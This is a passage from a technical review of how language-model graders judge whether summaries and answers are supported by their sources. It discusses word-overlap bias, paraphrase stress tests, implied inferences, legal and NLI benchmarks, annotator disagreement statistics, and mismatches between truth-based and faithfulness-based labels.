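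| Plausible added detail | The patient takes insulin | The patient injects insulin twice a day | Few errors | Miss |

Researchers have tested paraphrase and added detail far more than the other types. For causes read into a sequence, there are almost no figures.

### How word overlap misleads a grader

A grader can misjudge paraphrases even if its instructions allow paraphrasing. Claims that share many words with the source are usually supported, and a model may rely on that pattern. In the Leeds example, "The Leeds plant closed on 3 May" has six pairs of adjacent words, and five of them occur in the source, but the date is wrong. "The factory shut in early March" shares no pairs with the source but is supported. A grader that relied on shared words would wrongly accept the first claim and wrongly reject the second.

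Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic checkers on LLM-AggreFact and found both kinds of error. Two of the checkers were prompted language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three were smaller models trained for the task. The researchers sorted claims by the share of their word pairs that occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when the overlap was low.

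This doesn't prove that overlap itself caused the errors. An unsupported claim with high overlap is often a copied sentence with one wrong detail, which is hard for any reader to spot. A supported claim with low overlap may be an inference rather than a paraphrase, and a grader with a literal criterion would reject it for that reason. The prompted models are also old. On the related task of judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language models still respond strongly to passages that repeat the query's words.

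Comparing meanings instead of words does not solve the problem. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The detectors recognised wrong answers borrowed from other questions, but not errors written by ChatGPT. Of ChatGPT's errors, 87% were subtle rewordings or inferences that seemed to follow from the source. "The plant closed on 3 May" is about the same thing as the source, so a measure of similar meaning would probably give it a high score too.

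### Stress tests that reword the claim

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by rewording a claim without changing its meaning and grading it again. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, started with summaries that contained errors, each paired with a human-corrected version. They also had GPT-4 reword the summaries, for example by paraphrasing or simplifying them. A good score should rise after a correction but barely change after a rewording.

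Of the six measures they tested, only GPT-4o-mini with a short grading prompt behaved this way consistently. The scores from some of the others, mostly models trained to score consistency, changed more after harmless edits than after real corrections. This result is more favorable to prompted graders than Godbole and Jia's, and the design is stronger because each summary is compared with edited versions of itself. Part of the overlap effect may therefore come from what low-overlap claims contain rather than how they are worded.

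Several of the trained metrics also respond to words that carry no information. Ramprasad and Wallace appended a sentence to summaries asserting that the summary entails the information in the document. In one example, which they chose for its large effect, this raised the score of a claim about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76, which would have changed the verdict at a cut-off of 0.5. On average, such phrases raised these metrics' scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a real correction, but they hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores.

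*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) applied the same kinds of edit to summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. It tested six trained metrics but no prompted graders. Harmless edits again shifted the scores, most of all when GPT-4o rewrote statements as equivalent negations ("not inexpensive" for "expensive").

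The results for negation are less damning than they look, because some of the rewrites were wrong. One original summary states that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics", while the supposedly equivalent version states that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". A metric should give that sentence a lower score. Mujahid and colleagues found more contradictions in the negated summaries with an automatic check, but they attributed these mainly to the check reading one sentence at a time.

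Both studies measured only changes in scores. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often verdicts flip. Eleven open-weight models judged claims from scientific papers against a table or figure. Each claim had an original table or figure that supports it and an altered version that refutes it. Another language model then reworded the claims in five styles or inserted a single word.

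Flip rates were mostly below 15%. Correcting a claim's grammar or improving its fluency had little effect on how often the models accepted it, and most models' accuracy did not change significantly. One exception was Gemma 4 31B, which judged both versions of the evidence correctly for 61% of the original claims but only 56% of those rewritten in a cautious tone.

Some of the flips were probably correct. Four researchers checked 282 of the rewrites, from the styles most likely to alter a claim, and judged that 18% changed the original meaning. They often disagreed about which ones (kappa was 0.25, though kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same). A paraphrase test needs rewrites that people agree are equivalent, and such agreement is hard to get.

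### Rounding and arithmetic

A criterion that allows paraphrase does not determine how much a number may be rounded. If the source gives 46.6%, "about 47%" seems safe, "almost half" is arguable, and "half" is probably too loose. A literal grader may reject all three, while a lenient one may accept a wrong figure because it is close.

When Wu and colleagues inserted one hedging word, such as "approximately", into a claim, all eleven models accepted refuted claims more often, by 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Rewriting the whole claim in a cautious tone raised acceptance of refuted claims by 2.4 to 9.0 points. The models also accepted supported claims more often, so hedging acted much like a lower threshold for acceptance.

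Part of that increase is reasonable. If the altered table shows 47%, "46.6%" is false, but "approximately 46.6%" is a fair description. But the effect persisted when the researchers excluded rewrites with hedges before numbers and comparisons. The models seem to accept cautious-sounding claims more readily even when the hedge doesn't make a figure less precise.

None of these tests isolates arithmetic, such as turning 15 of 60 into a quarter, and FACTS Grounding largely excludes it.

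### Facts combined across sentences

Many false alarms on claims that combine facts occur because the grader never receives all the evidence at once, not because of the criterion it applies.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give the example of a four-sentence policy on free trials. One sentence limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who verify their identity, and a third allows eligible users one extension of seven days. Together, these sentences support the claim that verified new users can get a one-time seven-day extension of the free trial. A grader that reads two neighbouring sentences at a time finds no support for the claim in any pair. The RT4CHART system therefore checks each claim again against the whole source.

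Godbole and Jia measured how splitting a document affects the verdicts of a trained checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, by giving it either whole documents or pieces of about 500 words. For some claims, no single piece contained all the word pairs that the claim shared with the full document. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting the document changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5%.

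A little more context can raise scores considerably. Mujahid and colleagues scored human-written summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights against individual sentences from the judgments. The average from AlignScore, one of the trained metrics, rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each source sentence came with two neighbouring sentences on either side. The summaries have no human labels for faithfulness, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, but legal summaries written by people are presumably mostly supported.

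### Implied causes and attitudes

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest examples of a grader rejecting inferences that people endorse. The researchers divided interviews with eight school mathematics teachers into 712 excerpts, and five language models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of every excerpt. The models were instructed to convey what the speaker was trying to express and not to repeat or summarise the exact wording.

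Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all 3,560 interpretations on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service with built-in evaluation metrics. Its Faithfulness metric assesses whether a response stays grounded in the context provided, and its Correctness metric assesses whether the response is factually and logically right for the task. Trained human raters scored 60 of the interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters for each. The researchers then looked at the cases where the human average and the grader's score differed most. Their paper prints four, in shortened form:

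| Excerpt | Interpretation | Metric | Humans (1–5) | Grader (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | Faithfulness | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | An unreliable system frustrated the speaker | Faithfulness | 4.22 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker is an educator with extensive experience | Faithfulness | 2.22 | 5.00 |
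| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | Correctness | 2.44 | 5.00 |

Each row is a single response. An average of 4.89 across three raters and three criteria means that eight of the nine ratings were 5 and the other was 4.

The grader marked down the interpretation of astonishment because it was "not explicitly stated". It marked down the interpretation of frustration, which included both an attitude and its cause, because it went beyond the original content. Both judgments were correct under a literal criterion but false alarms under an inference-aware one. AWS's published Faithfulness prompt for a newer grader model allows common-sense inferences. If the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did too, the grader was stricter than its instructions.

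Han and colleagues say the "extensive experience" response scored high because it stayed close to the source's surface. That explanation doesn't fit the excerpt as printed, which mentions a maths teacher but no extensive experience. A consistently literal grader should have rejected the response, so this looks more like an ordinary grading error. The explanation fits the remark about professional development better, because the response repeats a topic that the speaker mentioned only to acknowledge a change of subject.

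The humans and the grader also used different rubrics. The human average includes nuance and coherence, while Faithfulness measures only whether the context supports the response. If a response is fully supported but says very little, a low human score and a top grader score are both correct.

The study offers limited evidence of how often these disagreements occur, because Han and colleagues chose the 60 responses for variety in speaker, length and completeness, not at random, and they describe the patterns of disagreement without counting them. Individual raters agreed only modestly, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.5 (where 1 is perfect agreement), although the averages of three raters were more reliable, at 0.74 to 0.78. Across the five models, the grader's Faithfulness scores correlated at 0.21 with human ratings of accuracy, but five models are far too few to estimate this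 correlation.

A grader that reads literally can also miss errors when a speaker is joking. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) quotes a chat about the singer Fergie's performance of the US national anthem. Alyssa writes that "the best part" is that Fergie acts as if she had nailed it, and a model's summary reported that Alyssa likes the performance. A grader that took Alyssa's words at face value could accept that claim, but one that considered what she meant should reject it.

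None of these studies reports an error rate for causal claims alone. The only measured case is the example of the frustrated teacher, and the grader may have rejected that claim because of the feeling it described rather than the cause it gave.

### Plausible details that the source lacks

The most common kind of invented detail in modern summaries may be one that is probably true. Ferracane and colleagues describe a chat in which Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Nothing in the chat confirms this, though most readers would assume it.

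The researchers call such additions circumstantial inferences. These made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, an early open model, but only 1% of those in summaries by the older BART. A ChatGPT grader with a simple prompt had a balanced accuracy of 60% on the newer models' summaries, compared with 73% on the older ones. The researchers consider some of these inferences reasonable in casual conversation but more dangerous in medicine, where a summary might infer diabetes from talk about blood sugar. In their data, a grader that accepts "their son" has missed an error, but it would be correct under an inference-aware criterion.

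Defining each type of error in the instructions seems to help graders. When a grader searched for unsupported passages with one general prompt, its balanced accuracy on the newer summaries was 64%. This rose to 68% with a separate prompt defining each type of error, including circumstantial inference. The difference was negligible on summaries by older models, where such inferences are rare. These results fit the idea that exact definitions help graders tell supported passages from unsupported ones, but searching several times could also have helped.

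The largest test of absent details is PARCEL, a legal benchmark from *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026). It contains 3,396 short claims about what a decision of New York's highest court held or why. A quarter of the claims are supported by the decision, half are refuted, and a quarter are absent, meaning the decision does neither. Seven models received the full decision and labelled each claim.

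| Grader | Absent claims accepted | Refuted claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.8% | 4.4% |
| All seven | 15.4% | 4.3% |

Every model accepted absent claims more often than refuted ones, but the gap varied widely. GLM-4.7 accepted about 81 of 849 absent claims and about 20 of 1,698 refuted ones, while Gemini 3 Flash had almost no gap. Llama 3.3 raised the average acceptance rate for absent claims considerably; the other six models averaged 9.9%. Across all seven, the models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of supported claims.

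Absence is probably harder to detect because a grader has to check the whole decision to establish that a detail is missing, whereas it can refute a claim by finding one conflicting sentence. Many claims with an absent detail are also mostly true, because the benchmark's creators had a language model take a supported claim and add something the decision does not mention, such as the length of a criminal sentence or a filing date.

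The hardest absent claims cited a relevant precedent that the decision never mentions. The models labelled 72% of these correctly, compared with 81% of absent claims with an invented procedural detail. These figures count "refuted" as a wrong label for an absent claim, a mistake that wouldn't matter in a grader that only accepts or rejects. The models correctly labelled 91% of refuted claims that swapped in a name from elsewhere in the same decision. If word overlap were the main cause of errors, these claims would have been harder than the ones citing a precedent, since the swapped name appears in the source and the precedent does not. Plausibility seems to have been a bigger problem for these models than word overlap.

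Graders don't all show the same gap between absence and contradiction, so a team can't assume that its own grader has the same weakness as the models in PARCEL. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a detector that marks the unsupported parts of an answer. On RAGTruth, its recall was 76% for obvious inventions and 83% for subtle ones, but only 16% and 18% for obvious and subtle contradictions. That data contains almost five times as much invented text as contradictory text, so a detector trained on similar data would have had few contradictions to learn from.

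A model's own knowledge can lead it to accept a detail that the source doesn't contain. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini sources altered to contain false statements. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one. With accurate sources, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared newer graders with human labels and found a similar tendency. The graders were slightly more lenient toward texts whose input was factually true.

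Outside knowledge also explains why models accepted one of the hardest claims in PARCEL, but they may have been right to accept it. The source is a decision affirming a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim describes the case as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what that section covers. Demir and Canbaz label the claim absent because the decision never uses these words, and they treat acceptance as a leak of legal knowledge. They are right under a strict entailment criterion, because the claim is knowledge-dependent, but a traffic lawyer might call it a paraphrase.

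## How far do people agree about which inferences are supported?

Disputes like the one over the traffic-law claim affect most of the error rates reported so far, because those rates are calculated with one human label per claim as the right answer. When people disagree about a claim, its label depends partly on who labelled it, and a grader that gives a different answer may be just as reasonable as the labeller.

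### How often summaries contain disputed claims

Ding and colleagues built the VeriGray benchmark to separate disputed sentences from clear ones. It contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They took documents and summaries from *FaithBench*, discarded its labels, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

Two graduate students labelled the sentences with a decision tree. They first decided whether a sentence stated a fact, and then whether the document supported it. They searched the web only if the document did not support it, and they had to cite a reliable page to label a sentence knowledge-dependent. A sentence counted as ambiguous if different readings led to different labels.

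| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Knowledge-dependent | 9% |
| Fabricated or contradicting the source | 15% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

The few remaining sentences state no fact. Another version of the paper has slightly different shares: 63% explicit, 13% implicit, 8% knowledge-dependent and 14% unfaithful.

The green-jacket sentence about Jack Nicklaus is knowledge-dependent because only outside knowledge links the jacket to the Masters Tournament. If such sentences have their own label, a golf fan and someone who has never watched golf can agree that the summary relies on an outside fact without deciding whether to allow it.

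How a team classifies knowledge-dependent or ambiguous sentences can affect a model's measured rate of unfaithful sentences more than its clear errors do. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 15% were knowledge-dependent or ambiguous, so its rate is about 6% if all of that 15% counts as faithful and about 21% if none does.

VeriGray gives less evidence about how reliably people can apply the tree. The second annotator seems to have reviewed the first annotator's labels instead of labelling the sentences independently. Five language models then graded the sentences, and the annotators rechecked their labels wherever any model's grade differed from theirs. They skipped sentences labelled knowledge-dependent or ambiguous in this last check, so they scrutinized the categories most open to dispute less than the clear ones.

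Ding and colleagues then tested graders on the sentences with a clear label, leaving out the knowledge-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact ones. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. In the other version it reached 80.0%, missing 32% of the unfaithful sentences and wrongly flagging about 8% of the faithful ones. These figures may slightly overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because its objections, along with those of four other models, were used to choose which labels to review.

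The graders labeled most knowledge-dependent sentences as faithful, even though their prompt defined the knowledge-dependent category and offered it as an answer. When GPT-5 could search the web pages that the annotators had collected, its knowledge-dependent verdicts were right more often, but it found no more of these sentences. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models don't detect when they use their own knowledge. A golf fan could easily read "green jacket" as "Masters champion" without noticing that this takes knowledge of golf.

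### "Benign" and "questionable" content

*FaithBench* was an earlier attempt to give borderline cases their own labels. Annotators marked unsupported parts of a summary as unwanted, benign or questionable. Benign content goes beyond the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. Questionable content is "not clearly a hallucination", and people may classify it differently. In the Leeds example, "They moved within Yorkshire" would presumably be benign. "The fire caused the closure" might be benign to one annotator, questionable to another and fully consistent with the source to a third.

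Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, labelled 750 summaries, with two or three people labelling each one. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Categories compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.749 |
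| Consistent / benign / unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.582 |

Even these values probably overstate how far people agree on their own. When the annotators first worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their disagreements, which raised alpha considerably, although they could keep any label they were confident in. On the other hand, the summaries were harder to judge than average, because the team chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about.

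The benign label also affects how models rank. When only unwanted content counted as an error, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained errors, and the model tied for third-best of ten. When benign and questionable content counted too, the figure rose to 83% and the model dropped to seventh.

Ding and colleagues argue that the two labels are too vague to apply consistently. For example, one article says that this is the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. Every annotator marked the summary as consistent, although the year comes from outside the article and would be benign under the definition. Another article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changed this to "Syrian airspace". Every annotator marked this as unwanted, but Ding and colleagues consider it ambiguous because "its" can be read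 in two ways.

The criticism seems right for "benign", which combines whether the source supports the content with whether a reader would welcome it. Two people can agree on the first and differ on the second. The criticism is less convincing for "questionable". Applying that label means predicting that other people will disagree, so some disagreement over it is to be expected. The examples show only that inconsistent labels exist, not how common they are.

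Some later work avoids the problem by dropping these cases. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) excluded summaries labelled benign or questionable from their main test of a grader. The grader accepted 79 of these 151 summaries and rejected the other 72.

### Partial support in the TREC 2024 study

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared people with GPT-4o on a much larger set of judgements. TREC is a long-running series of public evaluations of search systems. The study covered 45 submissions that answered 36 questions and cited passages for the sentences in each answer. A judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o's prompt included "according to the citation" as a suggested test, much like the one in AIS,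 but no rule for which inferences count.

For 22 of the questions, people judged 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with them on 56%. For the other 14 questions, people saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreed with it on 72% of 4,165 pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.33 without the labels and 0.57 with them (calculated from the published totals). Some of the increase probably came from people deferring to the label, though the questions also differed.

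When people judged without GPT-4o's labels, about five in six disagreements involved a "partial support" label from either GPT-4o or the human. People confirmed 76% of GPT-4o's "no support" verdicts and 66% of its "full support" verdicts, but only 33% of its "partial support" verdicts. Most commonly, GPT-4o called a pair partially supported and the human called it unsupported. Some of these were clear errors by GPT-4o, which sometimes chose "partial" because a passage was on the same theme as the sentence, though it supported nothing in it.

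Thakur and colleagues had another person and another model, Llama 3.1 405B, judge 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original human judges disagreed. The new human judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51–52% of them and with the original judges on 31–37%. Llama agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for pairs that people had originally judged without help and 0.46 for the rest, while its kappa with the original judges was below zero for both groups.

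This is weaker support for GPT-4o than it seems. GPT-4o and Llama each labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial", while the original judges labelled 47% "no support" and the new judge labelled 50% "full support". So the new judge was more lenient than everyone else, and often matched GPT-4o simply because GPT-4o was more lenient than the original judges. One extra person can't show what most people would say, and Llama may agree with GPT-4o because language models have similar tendencies.

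Even the errors that Thakur and colleagues list can depend on the criterion. In one example, an answer says that "some partners" took advantage of a singer's naivety, while the passage as printed describes only one such relationship. Thakur and colleagues count "full support" as the right label and GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake. A strict reader could defend GPT-4o, because the passage doesn't show that more than one partner did this.

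### Sentences with two legitimate readings

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone applied the same criterion, because the text has more than one meaning. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, give the example of a summary saying that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects, because the article reports no comments by him on Brexit.

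Professional linguists checked 770 sentences from meeting summaries for ambiguity, and two experts made the final decisions. The final count was 131 ambiguous sentences, or 17%. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was fairly high, with a kappa of about 0.73.

VeriGray's figure is under 1%. Part of the gap comes from Koupaee and colleagues' broader definition of ambiguity. Of their 131 sentences, 29% involved implicit reasoning. They illustrate this category with an article about a boy whose parents rescued him from a pit. The summary says that the parents "jumped in", which the article doesn't mention. Under VeriGray's definitions, that sentence would probably be a fabrication with a single reading. But even without the implicit-reasoning cases, about 12% of all sentences would still count as ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues' definition also covers vague wording and information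 taken out of context, and meetings may produce looser language than news. How much ambiguity a study finds therefore depends on how it defines ambiguity.

When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, every grading method they tested agreed better with the human labels. Some of the graders' apparent errors were probably defensible readings, although removing any group of hard cases would also tend to improve agreement.

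The researchers tried to detect ambiguous sentences by having Llama 3 70B judge each sentence's faithfulness 41 times and treating a close vote as a sign of ambiguity. This method had a balanced accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing, so a grader can evidently give the same answer every time to a question on which people would reasonably differ. A more elaborate method reached 71%. Several copies of the model generated arguments for and against faithfulness, and the model then assessed whether both sides had a sound case.

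### A hundred votes on one claim

Two or three annotators per claim are too few to show how opinions are distributed. The best evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the research field that grew out of the textual-entailment challenges. NLI annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and choose "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" (neither). A faithfulness grader would count entailment as supported and the other two as unsupported.

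*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews two large studies. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 people label each of nearly 500 pairs and concluded that the disagreement was more than noise. The ChaosNLI project then collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 pairs, and people still disagreed on most of them. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that such disagreement is widespread and can be meaningful.

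In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) looked for the causes of disagreement in 450 ChaosNLI pairs. The table shows five of their examples, with some wording shortened or changed. Each pair received 100 votes.

| Source | Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% of a hospital chain's beds lie empty | 58% of its beds are empty, said the report | 97 | 3 | 0 |
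| Technological advances generally come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Someone calls a thing absurd but says they can't help it, and Sir James nods | Sir James finds the thing absurd | 63 | 35 | 2 |
| A park received Corbett's name after India became independent | The park used to be named after Corbett | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| Visitors can hire windsurfing equipment on the beach at Tel Aviv | They can hire it all year round | 7 | 93 | 0 |

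The hospital and windsurfing claims both add something that the source lacks, but almost everyone accepted "said the report" and almost everyone rejected "all year round". People seem to overlook an addition when it isn't the point of the sentence. Jiang and de Marneffe warn that a summary shouldn't invent a report, however minor the phrase. If a benchmark's annotators accept such phrases, the benchmark will count a grader's correct objections to them as false alarms.

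If 63% of people would accept the claim about Sir James, two annotators chosen at random will give the same verdict on it only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²), and a majority of three will accept it 69% of the time. Almost a third of benchmarks labelled by a majority of three would therefore mark the claim "unsupported", and a grader that accepted it would be scored as having missed an unsupported claim, however good the grader was.

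Probable inferences like this one were the most common source of disagreement. They occurred in 165 of the 450 pairs, and at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label for only 13% of those pairs. Such disagreement is presumably rarer in ordinary summaries, because the 450 pairs came from a set on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed, and people judged each pair without surrounding text.

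Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that similar votes can have different causes. People may agree on roughly how likely it is that Sir James finds the thing absurd, but disagree about whether that is likely enough. The park claim depends on which time it refers to. It is true if it means the park had Corbett's name at some point in the past, and doubtful if it implies that the name has since changed. Stating a probability threshold could reduce disagreement about Sir James, but would not affect disagreement about the park.

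### Three causes and what guidelines can do about them

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) sorts the sources of disagreement in NLI into ambiguous text, unclear guidelines, and differences in what annotators know or how they understand the task. Separating carelessness, missing background knowledge and different standards of inference also helps people who write labelling guidelines, because each problem has a different remedy.

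Carelessness is common even among trained annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four people label 500 of the ChaosNLI pairs and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. For 188 pairs (37.6%), at least one label was no longer supported by anyone who had originally chosen it. In one pair, the source said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and an annotator had accepted the claim that they can cost as much as $5. All four people, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation for this label.

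Removing the explanations that the annotators who wrote them later rejected raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Removing those that most of the other annotators rejected, regardless of what the writer thought, raised it to 0.69. The second increase is partly automatic, since deleting unpopular labels is bound to improve agreement. Some annotators may also have rejected their own explanations because a good argument changed their minds, not because they had been careless. Even after the stricter removal, the pairs still had 1.28 different labels on average, so the second look removed many errors but left some pairs with more than one label.

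Labels for whole summaries seem especially prone to oversights. *Averaging Bias* examines summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all rejected at least one sentence. Such cases made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. A human reviewer checked 78 of the rejected sentences and found 61 unfaithful. The original annotators may have missed these errors, or they may have thought that a mostly correct summary deserved to pass. Labelling each sentence separately should help with both problems, while a clear rule that one unsupported sentence fails the summary would address only the second.

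A better definition of support can't do much about careless reading. Some judges in the TREC study overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Written explanations and a second reading are more promising, though they take more work and don't catch everything. Ding and colleagues thank a reader who corrected dozens of annotation errors that remained in VeriGray despite its checks.

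Differences in background knowledge are hard to handle with guidelines alone. The *FaithBench* annotators struggled in a trial run with passages that used European sports terms, and the team removed those passages. Guidelines can't supply that knowledge, but they can specify whether outside facts count. A rule against outside facts would make the golf fan and the non-fan agree, but only if the fan notices that "green jacket" needs explaining. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some human judges gave full support to unsupported sentences because they relied on their own knowledge of the topic. VeriGray's requirement to cite a web page seems a better safeguard than a rule alone, because annotators have to identify the fact they are adding.

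Guidelines can do more to reduce disagreement caused by different standards of inference than disagreement from other causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the second-round judgements of Weber-Genzel and colleagues with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of a pair from the strictness of the judge. Strictness varied slightly more than difficulty, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 in log-odds. Under this model, the average judge would accept about 90% of typical explanations, a judge one standard deviation stricter about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. These figures are rough because there were only four judges, but differences of that size could easily account for much of the disagreement over borderline claims.

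Chew and colleagues recommend better instructions when difficult items cause most of the disagreement, and keeping the different labels when it comes from lasting differences between annotators. That advice suits research on how people interpret a text. The operator of a faithfulness grader can instead decide whether a nod counts as agreement, or whether "closed after a fire" supports a claim about the cause. Guidelines with worked examples of deductions, implied causes and outside facts should therefore remove a good part of this disagreement. How much is unknown, because none of these studies compared vague and precise guidelines by giving the same claims to comparable groups of people.

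Some disagreement will remain under any rule that refers to what is probable or reasonable, since annotators still have to estimate how probable Sir James's agreement is. A ban on all inference would avoid that and probably produce the highest agreement among annotators, but it would also count the 13% of VeriGray sentences that the document implicitly supports as errors.

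## What happens when the human labels follow a different criterion?

When the human labels and the grader's instructions use different criteria, a grader that follows its instructions closely can score worse than one that follows them carelessly. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such mismatches are common enough to affect which grader scores best, although most of these studies can't fully distinguish a mismatch from an ordinary mistake.

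### Labels for truth, instructions for faithfulness

A large mismatch arises when the labels record whether an answer is true and the grader checks whether a source supports it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* measured the effect on 900 answers that three small open models gave to 300 factual questions. The source was each question's reference answer, often only a word or two.

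Under the study's faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim the reference does not support. Under its factual rule, an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong. The rules give different results for true additions, such as Juncker's title. One reference was "Melbourne", and a model answered that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. That answer passes the factual rule but fails the faithfulness rule.

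One annotator labelled all 900 answers under the factual rule and found 499 of them correct. A second annotator labelled a sample of 300 and agreed with the first on 90% of them. Seven models then graded the answers, with a prompt based on each rule in turn. The table pools the published counts for four of the models. An error is a grade that differs from the factual label.

| Grader | False alarms, faithfulness → factual prompt | Misses, faithfulness → factual prompt |
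|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, while the annotator rejected 153. GPT-5.4's kappa with the annotator on those answers was 0.02, compared with 0.62 with the factual prompt. Many of the rejections counted as false alarms probably followed the prompt's rule correctly. The mismatch also made GPT-5.4 look worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Its d′ over all 900 answers works out to about 1.6 with the faithfulness prompt and 2.2 with the factual one.

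Claude Opus 4.7 received the same faithfulness prompt but seems to have accepted most true additions. It agreed with the human labels more than the other six graders did, apparently because it didn't apply the rule as written. If the labels had followed the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 might have scored higher, but this is untested because the study included no human labels under that rule.

The factual prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt. To separate layout from content, the researchers wrote a short and a structured version of each rule and ran all four with GPT-5-mini:

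| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness rule | 266 false alarms, 13 misses | 317 false alarms, 15 misses |
| Factual rule | 60 false alarms, 67 misses | 56 false alarms, 60 misses |

The choice of rule mattered far more than the layout. Describing the faithfulness rule in more detail lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.31, as one would expect if the grader applied the rule more consistently while the human labels followed a different one.

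A further experiment tested whether the added details had caused the rejections by cutting 138 answers, all labelled correct by both annotators, down to the part that answered the question. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini had rejected 73 of the full answers, but it rejected only 32 of the shortened ones. The added details therefore explain more than half of these false alarms. Many of the remaining 32 may be real grading errors, though some of the shortened answers may still have contained extra detail.

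An operator who wants to know whether a system sticks to its documents needs the faithfulness rule and human labels that follow it, so none of this makes the factual rule better.

### Rechecking labels that graders dispute

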